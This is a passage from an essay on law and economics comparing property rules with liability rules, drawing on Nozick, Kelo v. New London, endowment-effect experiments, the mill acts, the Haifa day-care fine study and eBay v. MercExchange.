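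Killing cannot be allowed in exchange for compensation, because nobody can compensate the victim. Nozick's argument against allowing lesser injuries on the same terms relied partly on fear. Suppose anyone may break your arm if they pay you in full. In a town of 1,000 people, attackers break ten people's arms a year and compensate them for everything, including the fear they felt beforehand. The other 990 people were afraid too, but they get nothing. If each would have paid $100 to be free of the fear, $99,000 of harm goes uncompensated.

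A court could in principle add $9,900 to the bill for each arm and share out the money. But it would need to know how frightened each person was, and people would have good reason to exaggerate. The argument from fear is therefore strong in practice for arms, but only because it is hard to pay the right people. It is much weaker for docks, since few dock owners can have worried much that a ship would stay tied to their dock through a storm and then pay for the repairs.

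Nozick also asked who should benefit from the exchange. Under full compensation, the taker keeps the whole gain, as the town did at Guidacres. He thought justice required the taker to share it, and that making the taker negotiate first was the best way to find the right share.

That is persuasive for an ordinary sale, but emergencies seem different. On the figures above, a court that divided the gain equally would have awarded the dock owners $25,250 instead of $500. Most people would think this outrageous, because the company would have paid so much only to avoid a wreck, and the dock owners had done nothing to earn the money. A tug crew that towed the ship to safety could have claimed a generous salvage award, but the crew would have taken a risk. There is a better case for adding two nights' ordinary mooring fee to the cost of the damage.

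Nozick prefers negotiation where it is feasible. Where asking first is impractical, he would let people cross some boundaries and pay afterwards. This might cover the hiker, who can't find the owner of the cabin in a blizzard. It does not cover *Ploof*, because Putnam's caretaker was on the island and refused. The privilege of necessity overrides an actual refusal, so the difficulty of asking can't fully explain it. There is also no sign that the caretaker was holding out for money.

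### After full payment

Suppose a court knew exactly what each holder had lost, compensated everyone for their fear, gave the holder half of the gain, and cost nothing to run. Would anything still be wrong with letting people take what they want?

Nozick evidently thought so. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes his remark, from the same chapter, that a system of compensated crossings "embodies the use of persons as means". Later in the book he described ownership as the right to decide what happens to a thing. A right that guaranteed only welfare would also not protect you from unwanted help. Someone who rebuilt your kitchen against your wishes would not violate that right if you ended up better off on balance.

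An economist might answer that people value being asked, and that the court should include this value in the compensation. Coleman and Kraus allow that a payment could cover even an owner's interest in autonomy, but on the classical liberal view, being paid for autonomy would still not be the same as having it. Even if Steenberg had sent the Jacques a million dollars after crossing their field, and they had been delighted, the firm would still have made a decision that belonged to the Jacques.

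The objection to being used without consent therefore remains even after full payment, but it is hard to say how much weight it should have. No real court sets compensation perfectly. Our sense that the nap in the bed is wrong may partly be a habit formed in a world where people who take things usually pay too little, and we can't check it against a world where they pay in full.

It is easy to accept that the dock owner's objection in *Ploof* had to give way to four people's lives. The *Reynolds* is more troubling, because if the value of a ship is enough to justify using someone else's dock, Atlantic Cement could have pointed out that its plant was worth far more than the farms around it. But the shipowner had not chosen the storm, had no time to bargain and needed the dock for two nights, whereas Atlantic chose its site, could have approached the neighbours before building, and wanted to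 stay permanently.

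## Kelo v. New London: when the state sets the price

In 2000 the city of New London, Connecticut, approved a plan to redevelop Fort Trumbull, a neighbourhood on its waterfront. The plan was supposed to bring more than 1,000 jobs and higher tax revenue to a struggling city. The city's development agent bought most of the land by agreement, but nine owners refused to sell, so it began taking their property by eminent domain. Unlike the captain of the *Reynolds*, New London had time to negotiate, and it went ahead without the owners' consent.

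The nine owners had fifteen properties between them. Ten were home to the owner or a relative, and five were investments. Wilhelmina Dery had been born in her house in 1918 and had never lived anywhere else. Nobody claimed the buildings were in poor condition.

The United States Constitution allows eminent domain only for a "public use", and Susette Kelo and the other owners argued that clearing their homes for a private developer did not qualify. In *Kelo v. New London* (2005), the U.S. Supreme Court ruled against them, five to four. Justice Stevens wrote for the majority that economic development under a carefully considered plan served a public purpose. Justice Kennedy, concurring, added that the Constitution still forbade takings meant to favour a particular private party, with only incidental or pretextual benefits to the public. Justice O'Connor wrote in dissent that "nearly all real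 property is susceptible to condemnation on the Court's theory". Judge Jasen had made a similar complaint in *Boomer* about taking property for private use.

According to the O'Connor Institute's *Kelo v. New London*, the developer then failed to get financing and abandoned the project, leaving an empty lot. Other projects like it may also disappoint. In *Evaluation of Kelo's Political and Economic Impact*, Levine-Schnur and Wagner studied all of New York City's takings over twenty-nine years and challenged the belief that takings for economic development bring large economic benefits.

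Most of the argument about *Kelo* has been over public use, but the owners would have had less to complain about if the price had been fair. Outside briefs questioned whether the usual measure of compensation was fair, and Stevens answered in a footnote that the question was important but not before the court.

### What market value leaves out

That measure is fair market value, the price a willing buyer would pay a willing seller. *The Compensation Constraint and the Scope of the Takings Clause* describes it as the best settled part of this area of law. An owner who has already turned down that amount is not a willing seller at that price.

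*Taking Eminent Domain Apart* (Fennell 2004) divided the owner's uncompensated loss into the property's value to her above its market price, her chance of a share in the gain from the sale, and her freedom to decide whether and when to sell. Fennell (2013) notes that other scholars had recognised these elements in various forms. Thomas Merrill, for instance, had written of a "subjective premium", and Nicole Garnett of "dignitary harms".

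Suppose a city takes ten houses on one street. Each has a market price of $200,000 but is worth $260,000 to the family living there, who like their neighbours and have spent twenty years on the garden. A developer would pay $3 million for the whole street. Since the houses are worth $2.6 million to the families, putting the plots together creates a gain of $400,000. If the developer had kept half of this gain and the families had shared the other half equally, each family would have received $280,000.

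The city pays each family $200,000, which leaves each one $80,000 short. Of that shortfall, $60,000 is value above the market price and $20,000 is the lost share of the gain. The calculation does not include the lost power to refuse. If the city sells the land to the developer at cost, the developer gains $1 million, but $600,000 of that comes from the families.

The families' claim to compensation is strongest for the $60,000, because they are worse off by that amount. The Supreme Court has justified leaving such a shortfall uncompensated as "part of the burden of common citizenship" (quoted in *Fairness and Equity or Judicial Bait and Switch*). That is easier to accept when the land is for a road the families will use than when it is for a private development. The better justification is that a court can't easily tell how much a garden is worth to its owner.

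It is less clear whether the families should also get the $20,000. None of them created the gain, and owners hold out because they are competing for it. But a fixed share would avoid that problem, because it would require no bargaining. In New London the city assembled the land, so it is hard to see why a developer had a better claim to the whole gain than the families did.

As for the power to refuse, money can't restore it, for the reasons Nozick and the Kantians gave.

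### What owners receive in practice

Owners are legally entitled to market value, but they don't necessarily get it. Munch (1976), in *An Economic Analysis of Eminent Domain*, examined three urban renewal projects in Chicago, for which the city had acquired land between 1962 and 1970. She first estimated what 773 parcels would have sold for, using ordinary sales in similar parts of Chicago to work out how prices depended on tax assessments and other features, such as the number of tenants.

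The city paid 39 per cent more than market value on average, but the more a property was worth, the more the city paid relative to its market value. Roughly speaking, it paid about $5,000 for a property worth $7,000, market value for one worth $13,000, and perhaps two or three times market value for one worth $40,000.

Munch's explanation was the cost of going to court. The city had to use its own lawyers and get at least two appraisals in every case, however cheap the building, and it could handle several similar parcels together. An owner usually promised a lawyer a fraction of whatever the court awarded above the city's final offer. If the fraction was a third and the owner could hope to add at most $1,000, the lawyer would earn no more than $333 and would do very little work. An owner with $30,000 at stake could afford to contest the offer properly.

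Owners who settled received 1.45 times market value on average, compared with 1.27 times for those who went to court. A few very large awards raised the court average. By the geometric mean, which such awards distort less, owners who went to court received $9,475 for properties worth about $11,550.

Chicago's figures are weak evidence about attachment to a home, since tenants occupied most of the residential buildings. Munch also pointed out that the cost of assembling land should be above the average market price, because anyone buying adjoining plots will meet owners who value theirs above that price. Payments above market price might therefore have been about right for some owners. But for the pattern of payments to reflect attachment, the owners of expensive buildings would have to be attached to them and the owners of cheap buildings not, which she thought unlikely.

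No large study followed for over thirty years. In *An Empirical Study of Compensation Paid in Eminent Domain Settlements*, Chang (2010) then used about 80,000 sales to estimate the market value of 430 properties whose owners had settled with New York City between 1990 and 2002. More than half the owners had received less than his estimate. In *An Empirical Study of Court‐Adjudicated Takings Compensation in New York City*, Chang (2011) found that the courts usually ruled for the authority taking the land. He could estimate the value of only 27 properties in those cases, and all 27 owners had claimed more than his estimate.

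Some of the apparent mispayment in both cities must be error in the estimates, since a statistical model can't account for defects missing from its data, such as a leaking roof. Still, the evidence suggests that many owners get less than the market price, which already leaves out any extra value the property had to them.

Garnett, in *The Neglected Political Economy of Eminent Domain*, thinks scholars may nevertheless have overstated the problem, because the officials who choose the land can avoid property that people treasure. In the 1950s, for example, planners rerouted Chicago's freeways around Catholic churches. This protects a parish, which can organise and vote, but it probably does less to protect a single family that treasures its garden.

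### Mugs, pens and houses

The house's value to its owner, which we have put at $260,000, depends on how we measure it. Suppose she would refuse any offer below $260,000, but if she were renting next door, she would pay no more than $215,000 to move in. Paying her the market value of $200,000 would then fall short by $60,000 on the first measure and $15,000 on the second. This difference between what people would pay to get a thing and what they would demand to give it up is called the offer–asking gap.

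The best-known evidence for it is in *Experimental Tests of the Endowment Effect and the Coase Theorem* (Kahneman, Knetsch and Thaler, 1990). In the first experiment, 44 Cornell students began by trading tokens that the experimenters would redeem for a different amount of cash for each student. Theory predicted 11 trades in each of three rounds, and the students made 12, 11 and 10.

The experimenters then gave a mug, priced at $6 in the university bookstore, to every other student. Since seating decided who got one, about half of the 22 mugs should have changed hands. The students made four trades in the first round, one in the second, and two in each of the last two. The median owner wanted $5.25, while the median buyer would pay between $2.25 and $2.75. The tokens had traded freely under the same rules, so neither the trouble of trading nor confusion about the forms seemed to explain the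 result.

A later experiment added a third group, who could choose either a mug or a sum of money. They faced the same decision as the sellers, because both groups would go home with one or the other. But the median seller valued the mug at $7.12 and the median chooser at only $3.12, close to the buyers' $2.87. Most of the gap between sellers and buyers therefore came from reluctance to give the mug up.

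Kahneman and his colleagues also let 35 pairs of students bargain face to face. Twenty-nine pairs agreed on the sale of a ticket worth $3 to one student and $5 to the other. The same pairs then bargained over a bar of Swiss chocolate, and only seven bars changed hands, although 17 or 18 sales were expected because the bars had been allocated at random.

The paper predicts no such effect for goods held for resale, or for things the owner could easily replace at a lower price. If that is right, Wilhelmina Dery should have felt the effect strongly, while the owner of an investment property in Fort Trumbull should have hardly felt it at all.

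*The willingness to pay-willingness to accept gap, the "endowment effect," subject misconceptions* (Plott and Zeiler, 2005) suggested that the students had misunderstood what the experimenters were asking. In ordinary life, sellers benefit from asking a high price and buyers from offering a low one, and people may keep this habit even when it can't help them. When participants received training and paid practice and answered anonymously, the gap between selling and buying prices for mugs disappeared.

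A reassessment with the same main title confirmed that these procedures produced no gap for mugs, but found that one remained for lottery tickets. Plott and Zeiler (2011), in *The Willingness to Pay*, replied that they had set out to test goods such as mugs, and that changing the procedures could make the gap for those goods appear or disappear. Fehr, Hakimov and Kübler (2015), in *The willingness to pay–willingness to accept gap*, could not reproduce the original finding. *Against Endowment Theory*, an article for lawyers, is the most skeptical of the gap and concludes that mere ownership probably has no effect on people's willingness to trade.

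It seems that the gap often appears and that nobody has settled why. The answer matters less for eminent domain than one might expect. A student has owned her mug for a few minutes, so only ownership itself could make her value it more. A family that has lived somewhere for twenty years has friends nearby and a house arranged to suit it, so it would value its home above the market price even if Plott and Zeiler were right about the mugs. The experiments matter more for deciding how far to believe a high asking price.

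### Does the remedy create the attachment?

The students with mugs could refuse to sell. Rachlinski and Jourden (1998), in *Remedies and the Psychology of Ownership*, asked whether people would be as attached to something that others could take by paying damages.

They gave 804 business students at the University of Illinois one of two stories. In one, the student helped run a charity that protected a pond where birds nested, and a company's helicopters were disturbing the birds. Some students read that the charity had the right to stop the flights and could sell it, while others read that the charity could buy that right. The charity could use the money from selling the right, or the money saved by not buying it, to protect an island where seals bred. The story also varied the remedy for violating the right, which was an injunction, high damages that the company would probably not want to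 pay, or low damages that it probably would.

With an injunction, 48 per cent of the potential sellers refused to sell, but only 29 per cent of the potential buyers would buy. With low damages, the figures were 30 and 27 per cent. The other story, about a firm that needed a rare plant to make a pesticide, gave a similar result. Across both stories, people's preference for keeping what they had was 0.59 points on a five-point scale under an injunction, and close to zero under either level of damages.

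Rachlinski and Jourden concluded that the power to refuse is a large part of what makes something feel owned. They thought this explained why the neighbours in *Boomer* had appealed against the kind of remedy they got, not the size of the award. (The sums the neighbours later asked for suggest that money mattered to some of them as well.)

The evidence is weaker than the number of students suggests. Nobody owned or paid for anything, and the students named no prices. Oddly, in the plant story, they were more willing to buy the right than to keep it when damages were high. The injunction also made the right more secure, so the study can't show whether people cared about being asked or only about being certain to keep what they had.

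If the finding is right, choosing a rule becomes harder, because a liability rule might reduce the attachment that it fails to compensate. An economist could welcome this, since people would trade more readily. But one could equally say that the rule had destroyed something valuable, and that the holders' lower valuations reflect the loss. American homeowners seem attached to their homes even though the homes have always been subject to eminent domain, perhaps because a taking is unlikely and everyone except the state still needs the owner's consent.

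### Adding a bonus

The simplest remedy is to pay a fixed percentage above market value. Legislatures tried this in the nineteenth century for land flooded by mills, and several American states raised compensation after *Kelo*. Michigan amended its constitution in 2006 to guarantee at least 125 per cent of market value to people who lose their main home. India's 2013 land acquisition law doubles the basic compensation, which is already a multiple of market value in some rural areas.

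The table shows how bonuses of 25 and 100 per cent would work on the street of $200,000 houses. The last column shows how much the developer's project must be worth to cover the cost of taking all ten houses.

| Payment per house | Owner who values it at $205,000 | Owner who values it at $260,000 | Project must be worth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Market value: $200,000 | loses $5,000 | loses $60,000 | $2 million |
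| 25% bonus: $250,000 | gains $45,000 | loses $10,000 | $2.5 million |
| 100% bonus: $400,000 | gains $195,000 | gains $140,000 | $4 million |

A bonus gives most families more than they need or less, because it takes no account of who is attached. It does help to screen out bad projects. If the street is worth $2.6 million to the families and $2.3 million to the developer, the city should leave it alone. At market value the taking looks profitable, and with a 25 per cent bonus it doesn't. A 100 per cent bonus would also stop the original $3 million project, which was worth doing. (In India the bonus may partly correct the starting figure, since buyers and sellers often register a price below the true one to save tax.)

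A percentage bonus also carries over any mistake in the valuation. If Chicago had added 25 per cent to what it paid, the owner of the $7,000 building would have received another $1,250, for a total of $6,250, which is still less than the building was worth. An owner who had already been paid $80,000 for a $40,000 building would have received another $20,000.

### Letting owners name the price

The owner knows what her house is worth to her, but she will exaggerate if doing so has no consequences. Bell and Parchomovsky (2006), in *Taking Compensation Private*, would let her name her price once the government has chosen her property. The government would then have to pay that price or give up the taking. If it gave up the taking, she could never sell the house for less than that price, and the price would also affect her property tax.

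An owner who names $400,000 for her $260,000 house therefore risks being left with a house she can't sell. But she faces that penalty only if the government gives up on taking the house. If the other nine families have sold and the developer can't build around her, she may reasonably expect the city to pay, so the scheme brings back some of the holdout problem that eminent domain is meant to solve.

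Eric Posner and the economist Glen Weyl proposed a much more sweeping system in their book *Radical Markets* (2018). Everyone would declare a price for each thing they own and pay an annual tax on that price, and anyone could buy the thing for that amount. This would put every holding under a liability rule, although the holder, rather than a court, would set the price.

The tax keeps the declared price down. Suppose there is a 5 per cent chance each year that someone will buy the house if its owner declares her true value of $260,000. Declaring $1,000 more would bring her an extra $1,000 if a buyer still came, or about $50 on average. With a 5 per cent tax, it would also cost her $50. Declaring $1,000 less would save $50 in tax and lose about $50 on average, so she gains nothing by misstating her value. With a 2 per cent tax, the extra $1,000 would cost only $20 and she would declare too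 much, while with a 10 per cent tax she would declare too little.

The tax therefore has to match the chance of a sale, which differs from one owner to another. If her house would fetch only $200,000, few strangers will pay $260,000 for it. Suppose the chance of a sale in any year is close to zero at that price and 3 per cent at $220,000. At a 5 per cent tax, declaring $260,000 costs her $13,000 a year. Declaring $220,000 costs $11,000, plus a 3 per cent chance of losing $40,000, which is $1,200 on average. The lower figure saves her $800 a year on average, but she risks having a stranger buy her home for $40,000 less than it is worth to her.

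Taiwan tried a narrower version from 1954 to 1977. Chang, in *Self-Assessment of Takings Compensation*, found that most landowners declared less than their land was worth, and that this was rational. If the chance of losing the land is one in a thousand, for example, declaring $1,000 less costs the owner $1 on average, so even a small tax gives the owner a reason to declare less.

Posner and Weyl argue mainly that ownership lets people keep things from others who would use them better, and that the tax makes owners take this into account. They would return much of the revenue to everyone in equal shares, so an average owner need not be poorer. But an owner who honestly declares that her house is worth $260,000 to her would pay $3,000 a year more than a neighbour who values an identical house at its market price, and both would get the same share back. She would pay the extra $3,000 for her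 attachment to the house every year, whether or not anyone wanted to buy it.

That seems a reasonable charge on someone keeping an empty plot off the market in the hope of a higher price. It is much harder to justify for a house like Wilhelmina Dery's. She would have had to either pay tax on a figure high enough to deter every buyer or accept that any stranger, not only the city, could make her leave.

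## The mill acts: when the taker is richer than the owner

From colonial times, many American legislatures let private mill owners flood other people's land without consent. A water mill needs a dam, and the dam pushes water back over the land upstream. At common law, the owners of that land could sue each time it flooded or have the dam pulled down. The mill acts replaced these remedies with a lump sum or an annual payment. A jury or a committee usually set the amount.

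The early acts mostly served grist mills, which ground grain for anyone at tolls fixed by law. Massachusetts later extended its act to any water-powered factory, and many other states did the same. By the time the U.S. Supreme Court ruled on a mill act in *Head v. Amoskeag Manufacturing Company* (1885), most states had one.

The Amoskeag company made cotton, woollen and iron goods at a waterfall on the Merrimack River in New Hampshire. It had spent several million dollars on its works, and its dam flooded land belonging to a man named Head. The two sides could not agree on a price, so the company used the state's 1868 act. Under that act, a committee of three disinterested people, or a jury if either side preferred, had to find that the flooding was or might be of public benefit and that the mill needed it. The committee or jury then estimated the damage, and the court added 50 per cent.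 Head's award was $572.43, including interest and the added 50 per cent, so the jury can't have put his loss at more than about $382. Once the company paid, it could flood the land permanently.

Head objected that the state had taken his property for a private use. His lawyer added that land may be worth far more as part of a reservoir than as land, and that a company that wants it for a reservoir should have to buy it.

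Justice Gray, writing for the court, declined to decide whether a factory's dam was a public use. He treated the act as a regulation of rights that all the owners along a river share. None of them can use the river's power without backing up the water, so the legislature may decide who gives way and how much they are paid. He compared them to co-owners of a house, any of whom can force a division or a sale, and to part-owners of a ship, a majority of whom can send it to sea if they give the others security for their shares.

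The comparison with a house fits the company's case poorly, because co-owners who have to sell divide the proceeds, whereas Head received one and a half times his loss and no share in the value of the water power. The comparison with a ship fits better, because the owners who object to a voyage get no part of its profits. But those owners chose to own a ship together, and Head had made no such choice with the company.

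The act also let mill owners keep their veto. Nobody could use the act to injure an existing mill, or a site where someone had lawfully built and used a mill dam. Head's land was therefore protected from the company by a liability rule, whereas another mill would have had the protection of a property rule.

### Did the acts subsidise industry?

The historian Morton Horwitz argued in *The Transformation of American Law* (1977) that judges and legislators had helped business at the expense of farmers, workers and consumers, throwing the cost of development on "the weakest and least active elements in the population". He claimed that the Massachusetts mill act in effect forced landowners to lend money to the mills, and that it let a mill owner destroy land worth far more than the mill gained.

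In *Twice-Told Tales*, an economist's reply to Horwitz, Wahl (2002) asks why any mill owner would do that when he had to pay for the actual damage. She compares the acts to workers' compensation, which takes away the chance of a large award in court but makes some payment nearly certain. If mills did get a subsidy from flooded farmers, she adds, competition would have passed much of it on to customers through cheaper cloth.

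Other critics accuse Horwitz of choosing cases that suited him and misreading some of them. Wahl also cites economic historians who found that inequality changed little in the period, though she admits that this can't show what would have happened under different laws.

Her main reply depends on the awards being accurate, and she has doubts about that. If a jury used the current year's damage to set the payment for later years, the mill owner could then raise the water without paying more. Juries may also have ignored the interest landowners lost while waiting for the first payment. She concludes that without figures comparing awards with losses, we can't tell whether the mills got a windfall.

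Even perfectly accurate awards would not fully answer Horwitz's complaint. A farmer with the right to have the dam pulled down might have asked for a share of the water power's value, and the acts took that chance away. Whether this counts as a subsidy depends on whether one thinks the farmer was entitled to that share. There was a good reason to deny it, since a mill owner whose dam flooded ten farms would have faced ten possible holdouts.

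### What a taker's wealth changes

Suppose a meadow is worth $130 to its owner, and a court would price it at $100. A taker who expects to gain $101 from it will pay the $100 and take it. The taker is $1 better off, the owner is $30 worse off, and together they are $29 worse off. Under a property rule, the owner would refuse to sell, because the taker could not profitably offer more than $101.

This example works even if nobody is rich, but wealth makes bad takings more frequent, because a person to whom $100 is trivial will pay it for almost anything, including a whim.

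Wealth matters under a property rule too. If a mill company and a young farmer both want to buy the same meadow, the company can usually outbid him. But an owner who can refuse to sell can hope for a higher price from a richer buyer. Under a liability rule, the buyer's wealth makes her more likely to lose the meadow but doesn't increase what she receives.

Dollars also become a poor measure of how much the two people care. Suppose the owner has $100,000, the taker has $100 million, and a dollar matters a thousand times as much to her as to him. The exact ratio is a guess, but most people would accept that a dollar matters more to her. If he would pay up to $5,000 for the meadow, then at that ratio it does him as much good as $5 would do her.

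| What the taker pays | Owner's gain or loss | Taker's gain in dollars | Taker's gain on the owner's scale |
|---|---|---|---|
| $100, without consent | −$30 | $4,900 | $4.90 |
| $130, without consent | $0 | $4,870 | $4.87 |
| $2,000, by agreement | $1,870 | $3,000 | $3.00 |

In total dollars, the taking at $100 produces a gain of $4,870, and an economist would call it efficient. On the owner's scale, it does about $25 of harm. That harm comes from the price rather than the transfer itself, since at $130 nobody loses and at $2,000 both people do well.

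A poor owner may still sell for much less than $2,000, because she needs money sooner than the taker needs a meadow. But she will not knowingly sell for less than the $130 the meadow is worth to her.

### Buying a whole town

A rich taker can also take many things at once, which makes the market price a worse measure of the loss. The price of a house is what one more house will sell for, and the people who sell at that price are those who least mind leaving.

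Suppose a town has 1,000 houses that sell for $200,000 each, and the values their owners place on them are spread evenly between $200,000 and $400,000. Someone who needs one house can buy from an owner who was about to move anyway, and nobody loses. But if a taker acquires all 1,000 at the market price, the owners receive $200 million for houses worth $300 million to them.

A company that had to buy by agreement would face rising prices. After the first 500 owners had sold, the next would want about $300,000. Under a liability rule based on the market price, the company would pay no more for the last house than for the first.

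The true loss is probably larger than $100 million. The families must now find 1,000 houses elsewhere, and prices in the next town will rise when they all arrive. Each family also valued living near the others. A court that prices the houses one at a time will not count the loss of the town, because the street is much the same when only one neighbour moves away.

### The day-care experiment

The price of a taking may change how people feel about doing it, as well as whether it is worthwhile. Gneezy and Rustichini (2000), in *A Fine is a Price*, tested this at ten private day-care centres in Haifa, Israel, where a teacher had to stay late whenever parents arrived after the four o'clock closing time.

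For four weeks the researchers only counted late arrivals. They then chose six centres at random to announce a fine of 10 shekels (about $2.70) per child for parents who were ten or more minutes late. A babysitter earned 15 to 20 shekels an hour, so the fine was a good price for half an hour of childcare. After twelve weeks the centres dropped the fine without explanation, and the researchers kept counting for another four weeks.

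| Average late arrivals per centre each week | Six centres with the fine | Four centres without it |
|---|---|---|
| Before the fine (weeks 1–4) | 8.0 | 10.0 |
| While the fine applied (weeks 5–16) | 16.4 | 9.2 |
| After its removal (weeks 17–20) | 18.7 | 8.3 |

Lateness doubled under the fine and stayed high when it ended. Gneezy and Rustichini offer two explanations and say that their data can't show which is right. The parents may have feared some unknown penalty, such as losing their child's place, and learned from the fine that nothing so bad would happen. Or they may have seen the teacher's patience as a kindness they should not abuse, until the fine led them to see it as a service they could buy, which they kept using when it became free.

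If the first explanation is right, we can learn little from the experiment about the mill owner, because he could read in the statute what flooding would cost him and had no unknown penalty to fear. If the second is right, a legal price might make him less reluctant to flood a neighbour. Even then the comparison is imperfect, because the mill owner paid the farmer he flooded. The parents' fines went to the centre's owner and the teachers who stayed late got nothing, so a parent who felt that he had paid for the teacher's time was mistaken.

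*Compensation and Incentives to Breach* describes an experiment that is closer in this respect. People needed a smaller gain elsewhere to abandon a deal when the law would compensate the disappointed partner. That may be sensible, since the compensation reduces the harm they do, but it is worrying when the compensation is too low.

The day-care result is also less secure than its fame suggests. Gneezy and Rustichini (2005), in *The Second Day-Care Center Study*, followed ten centres and reported a similar rise in lateness at the six that introduced a fine and no change at the other four. The rise was larger among families who had often been late before. But when Metcalf, Satterthwaite and colleagues (2020), in *Is a Fine Still a Price*, tried to reproduce the effect in a survey, the fine reduced lateness, and people went back to their old behaviour when it ended. As Metcalf and her colleagues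 accept, people answering a survey don't have a child waiting, so the survey does not refute the field study, but it does suggest that the effect depends on circumstances nobody has yet identified.

The original study does not show that a large fine would fail. Gneezy and Rustichini say that a large enough fine would work, and they mention American centres that charge heavily by length of delay and seem to have few late parents. The safest conclusion is that charging a small price can be worse than charging nothing.

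### Would accurate damages be enough?

Most economists would answer the worry about rich takers by telling courts to set the right price. Wahl argues that when the law moves from requiring consent to requiring payment, no one really loses if courts calculate the damages correctly. The table of meadow prices supports her argument, since a payment of $130 leaves the owner no worse off, however rich the taker is and however slight his reason.

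If the result still seems unfair because the taker has so much, economists advise taxing him. Kaplow and Shavell made the standard argument for this in 1994. If a dam is worth $1,000 to a rich man and does $700 of damage, a court that charges him double the damage, or $1,400, because he is rich will stop him building it and waste $300. Higher damages for richer people also make it a little less attractive to become rich, just as an income tax does. A tax that took the same amount from him would still have that effect, but it wouldn't stop him building the dam, and it would also help poor people whose land the dam doesn't affect.

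This is a strong argument against using damages to make society more equal. It is less helpful to an owner whom the court has underpaid, because a tax on the taker doesn't get her the missing $30. The argument also assumes that legislators will pass the tax. Accurate damages still leave the whole gain with the taker, which Nozick thought unjust.

So a taker's wealth does little damage when the price is right. When the price is too low, richer takers will pay it more often and can afford to underpay more owners. Official prices for land are often too low, which raises the question of whether another rule could limit the damage.

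### Three possible limits

Finland and several other European countries set some criminal fines according to the offender's daily income. A person who earns $100 a day might owe $100, and one who earns $10,000 a day might owe $10,000 for the same offence. This makes sense for speeding, which the state wants rich and poor to avoid equally. It is a worse way of pricing a taking, where the aim is to allow the useful ones. If the holder keeps the $10,000, she has a reason to put her property in a rich person's way. The court could give her only her loss and send the rest to the treasury, but then she would be no better protected against underpayment. Income is also hard to define for a company, whose shareholders may be ordinary savers, and a rich taker could act through a subsidiary with no income at all. (So could the owner of a well-funded AI system.)

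A fixed multiple is easier to apply. New Hampshire's 50 per cent addition would raise the price of the meadow, which its owner values at $130, from $100 to $150. That would stop the taker who gains $101. The man who would pay $5,000 would still take it, but the owner would come out $20 ahead. No moderate multiple will deter a taker who cares nothing for money, so its only benefit in that case is the extra money the owner receives. A fixed multiple also has the same weaknesses as the bonuses that some states adopted after *Kelo*. Punitive damages can go much higher, but they suit acts that the law wants to stop altogether.

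The third possibility is to limit how often one taker may use the rule. A company might take five houses in a town without consent but need consent for the sixth. This limits bulk taking, but it lets owners hold out again when a project needs many adjoining plots, and a company could avoid the limit by splitting itself into several. A price that rises with each taking seems better. If the five-hundredth house in the example cost $300,000, as it would in a voluntary purchase, the company would have to take into account the losses of the more attached families.

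None of these limits stops a rich man from flooding a valley because he would like a lake. New Hampshire's act could stop him, at least in principle, because it required that the dam be of possible public benefit and that the mill need the flooding. Head's lawyer complained that a benefit that merely "may be" public was too easy to prove, and for a large manufacturer it probably was. But the test depended on the purpose of the flooding, so a rich man could not meet it by offering more money.

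## eBay v. MercExchange: patents after automatic injunctions

New Hampshire's mill act made a taker's rights depend on what the taker wanted the land for. Since 2006, American courts in patent cases have looked at what the holder does with the patent. They usually let a company stop a rival from using its invention if the company sells the invention itself, but usually make it accept money if it only licenses patents.

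A patent lets its owner stop everyone else from making, using or selling an invention, normally until 20 years after the application. A permanent injunction orders an infringer to stop for as long as the patent lasts, so an infringer who wants to continue must buy a licence at a price the owner accepts. If the court refuses the injunction, only a liability rule protects the patent, and the infringer can continue by paying an ongoing royalty for future use, which the court sets if the parties can't agree.

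### Why courts stopped infringers

The first American patent laws let inventors recover only damages. Congress authorised injunctions in 1819, and by the middle of the century a patent owner who proved infringement could expect one.

Seaman (2016), in *Permanent Injunctions in Patent Litigation After eBay*, describes the usual reasons for protecting patents with injunctions. Inventors can't physically keep others from using an idea, so without legal protection anyone could use an invention without having paid to develop it. Courts also struggle to work out what a patent owner has lost, because every patent covers something new. The first reason shows that inventors need some protection, but an accurate royalty would protect them too. The case for injunctions therefore rests mainly on how hard it is to set an accurate royalty, which was also Smith's argument about unusual rocks.

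A patent owner did not have to use the invention to get an injunction. In a 1908 case, the Eastern Paper Bag Company had bought the patent on an improved bag-making machine but did not build the machine or let anyone else build it, because it feared the competition. The Supreme Court upheld an injunction against a rival. Courts made exceptions mainly to protect the public. In 1934, for example, an appeals court refused to shut Milwaukee's sewage plant over a patent, because the city would have had to empty raw sewage into Lake Michigan. By the early 2000s, owners who won their cases got an injunction about 95 per cent of the time.

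### The case

MercExchange, a failed start-up owned by the inventor Thomas Woolston, held a patent on an electronic market in which a central authority would help private buyers and sellers trust one another. It offered eBay a licence, and when the talks failed it sued, partly over the button that lets eBay's customers buy at a fixed price. In 2003 a jury awarded it $35 million. The trial judge cut $5.5 million that the jury had counted twice, and an appeals court cut another $4.5 million because one of the patents was invalid, leaving $25 million.

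The trial judge refused an injunction. He thought money was enough because MercExchange didn't use its patents and had been willing to license them. The Federal Circuit, which hears all American patent appeals, reversed under its general rule that an injunction follows a finding of infringement unless the case is exceptional.

In May 2006 the Supreme Court unanimously rejected both approaches. Justice Thomas's short opinion, which WIPO, the United Nations agency for intellectual property, publishes in full, objected to any rule that settled the matter in advance. University researchers and self-made inventors may have good reasons to license their work instead of raising the money to sell it themselves, so willingness to license can't disqualify an owner. But winning the case doesn't entitle an owner to an injunction either. The owner must show that

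- it has suffered an irreparable injury,
- money can't adequately compensate for that injury,
- the balance of hardships between the two sides favours an injunction, and
- an injunction would not harm the public interest.

Thomas called this four-factor test well established. Seaman reports that specialists in legal remedies had never heard of it. (The first two factors are also hard to tell apart, since an injury that money can repair is not irreparable.)

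Seven justices joined one of two further opinions, which gave trial judges rather different advice. Chief Justice Roberts, writing for three, pointed out that courts had granted injunctions in the vast majority of patent cases for nearly two centuries. He thought this unsurprising, because it is hard to protect a right to exclude others by letting them use the invention against the owner's wishes as long as they pay. Justice Kennedy, writing for four, answered that some modern cases were unlike the old ones, because some companies now existed mainly to collect licence fees and could use an injunction "as a bargaining tool to charge exorbitant fees". He thought damages might well be enough where the patent covered a small component of a product. He also worried about patents on business methods, some of which were vague and possibly invalid.

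When the case went back to the trial court, the judge again refused the injunction, writing in 2007 that MercExchange had used its patents "as a sword to extract money" rather than as a shield. According to Seaman, many later judges adopted this reasoning. eBay appealed against the rest of the judgment, but in early 2008 it bought the patent and two others for an undisclosed sum. The purchase fits Farnsworth's earlier guess that companies in patent disputes would be more willing to bargain after judgment than angry neighbours.

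### A $1 feature and a $50 redesign

Kennedy's worry about small components is usually called patent holdup. A video doorbell, for example, might use 100 patented parts. One patent might cover a way of saving battery power that makes each doorbell worth $1 more than the best unpatented method would.

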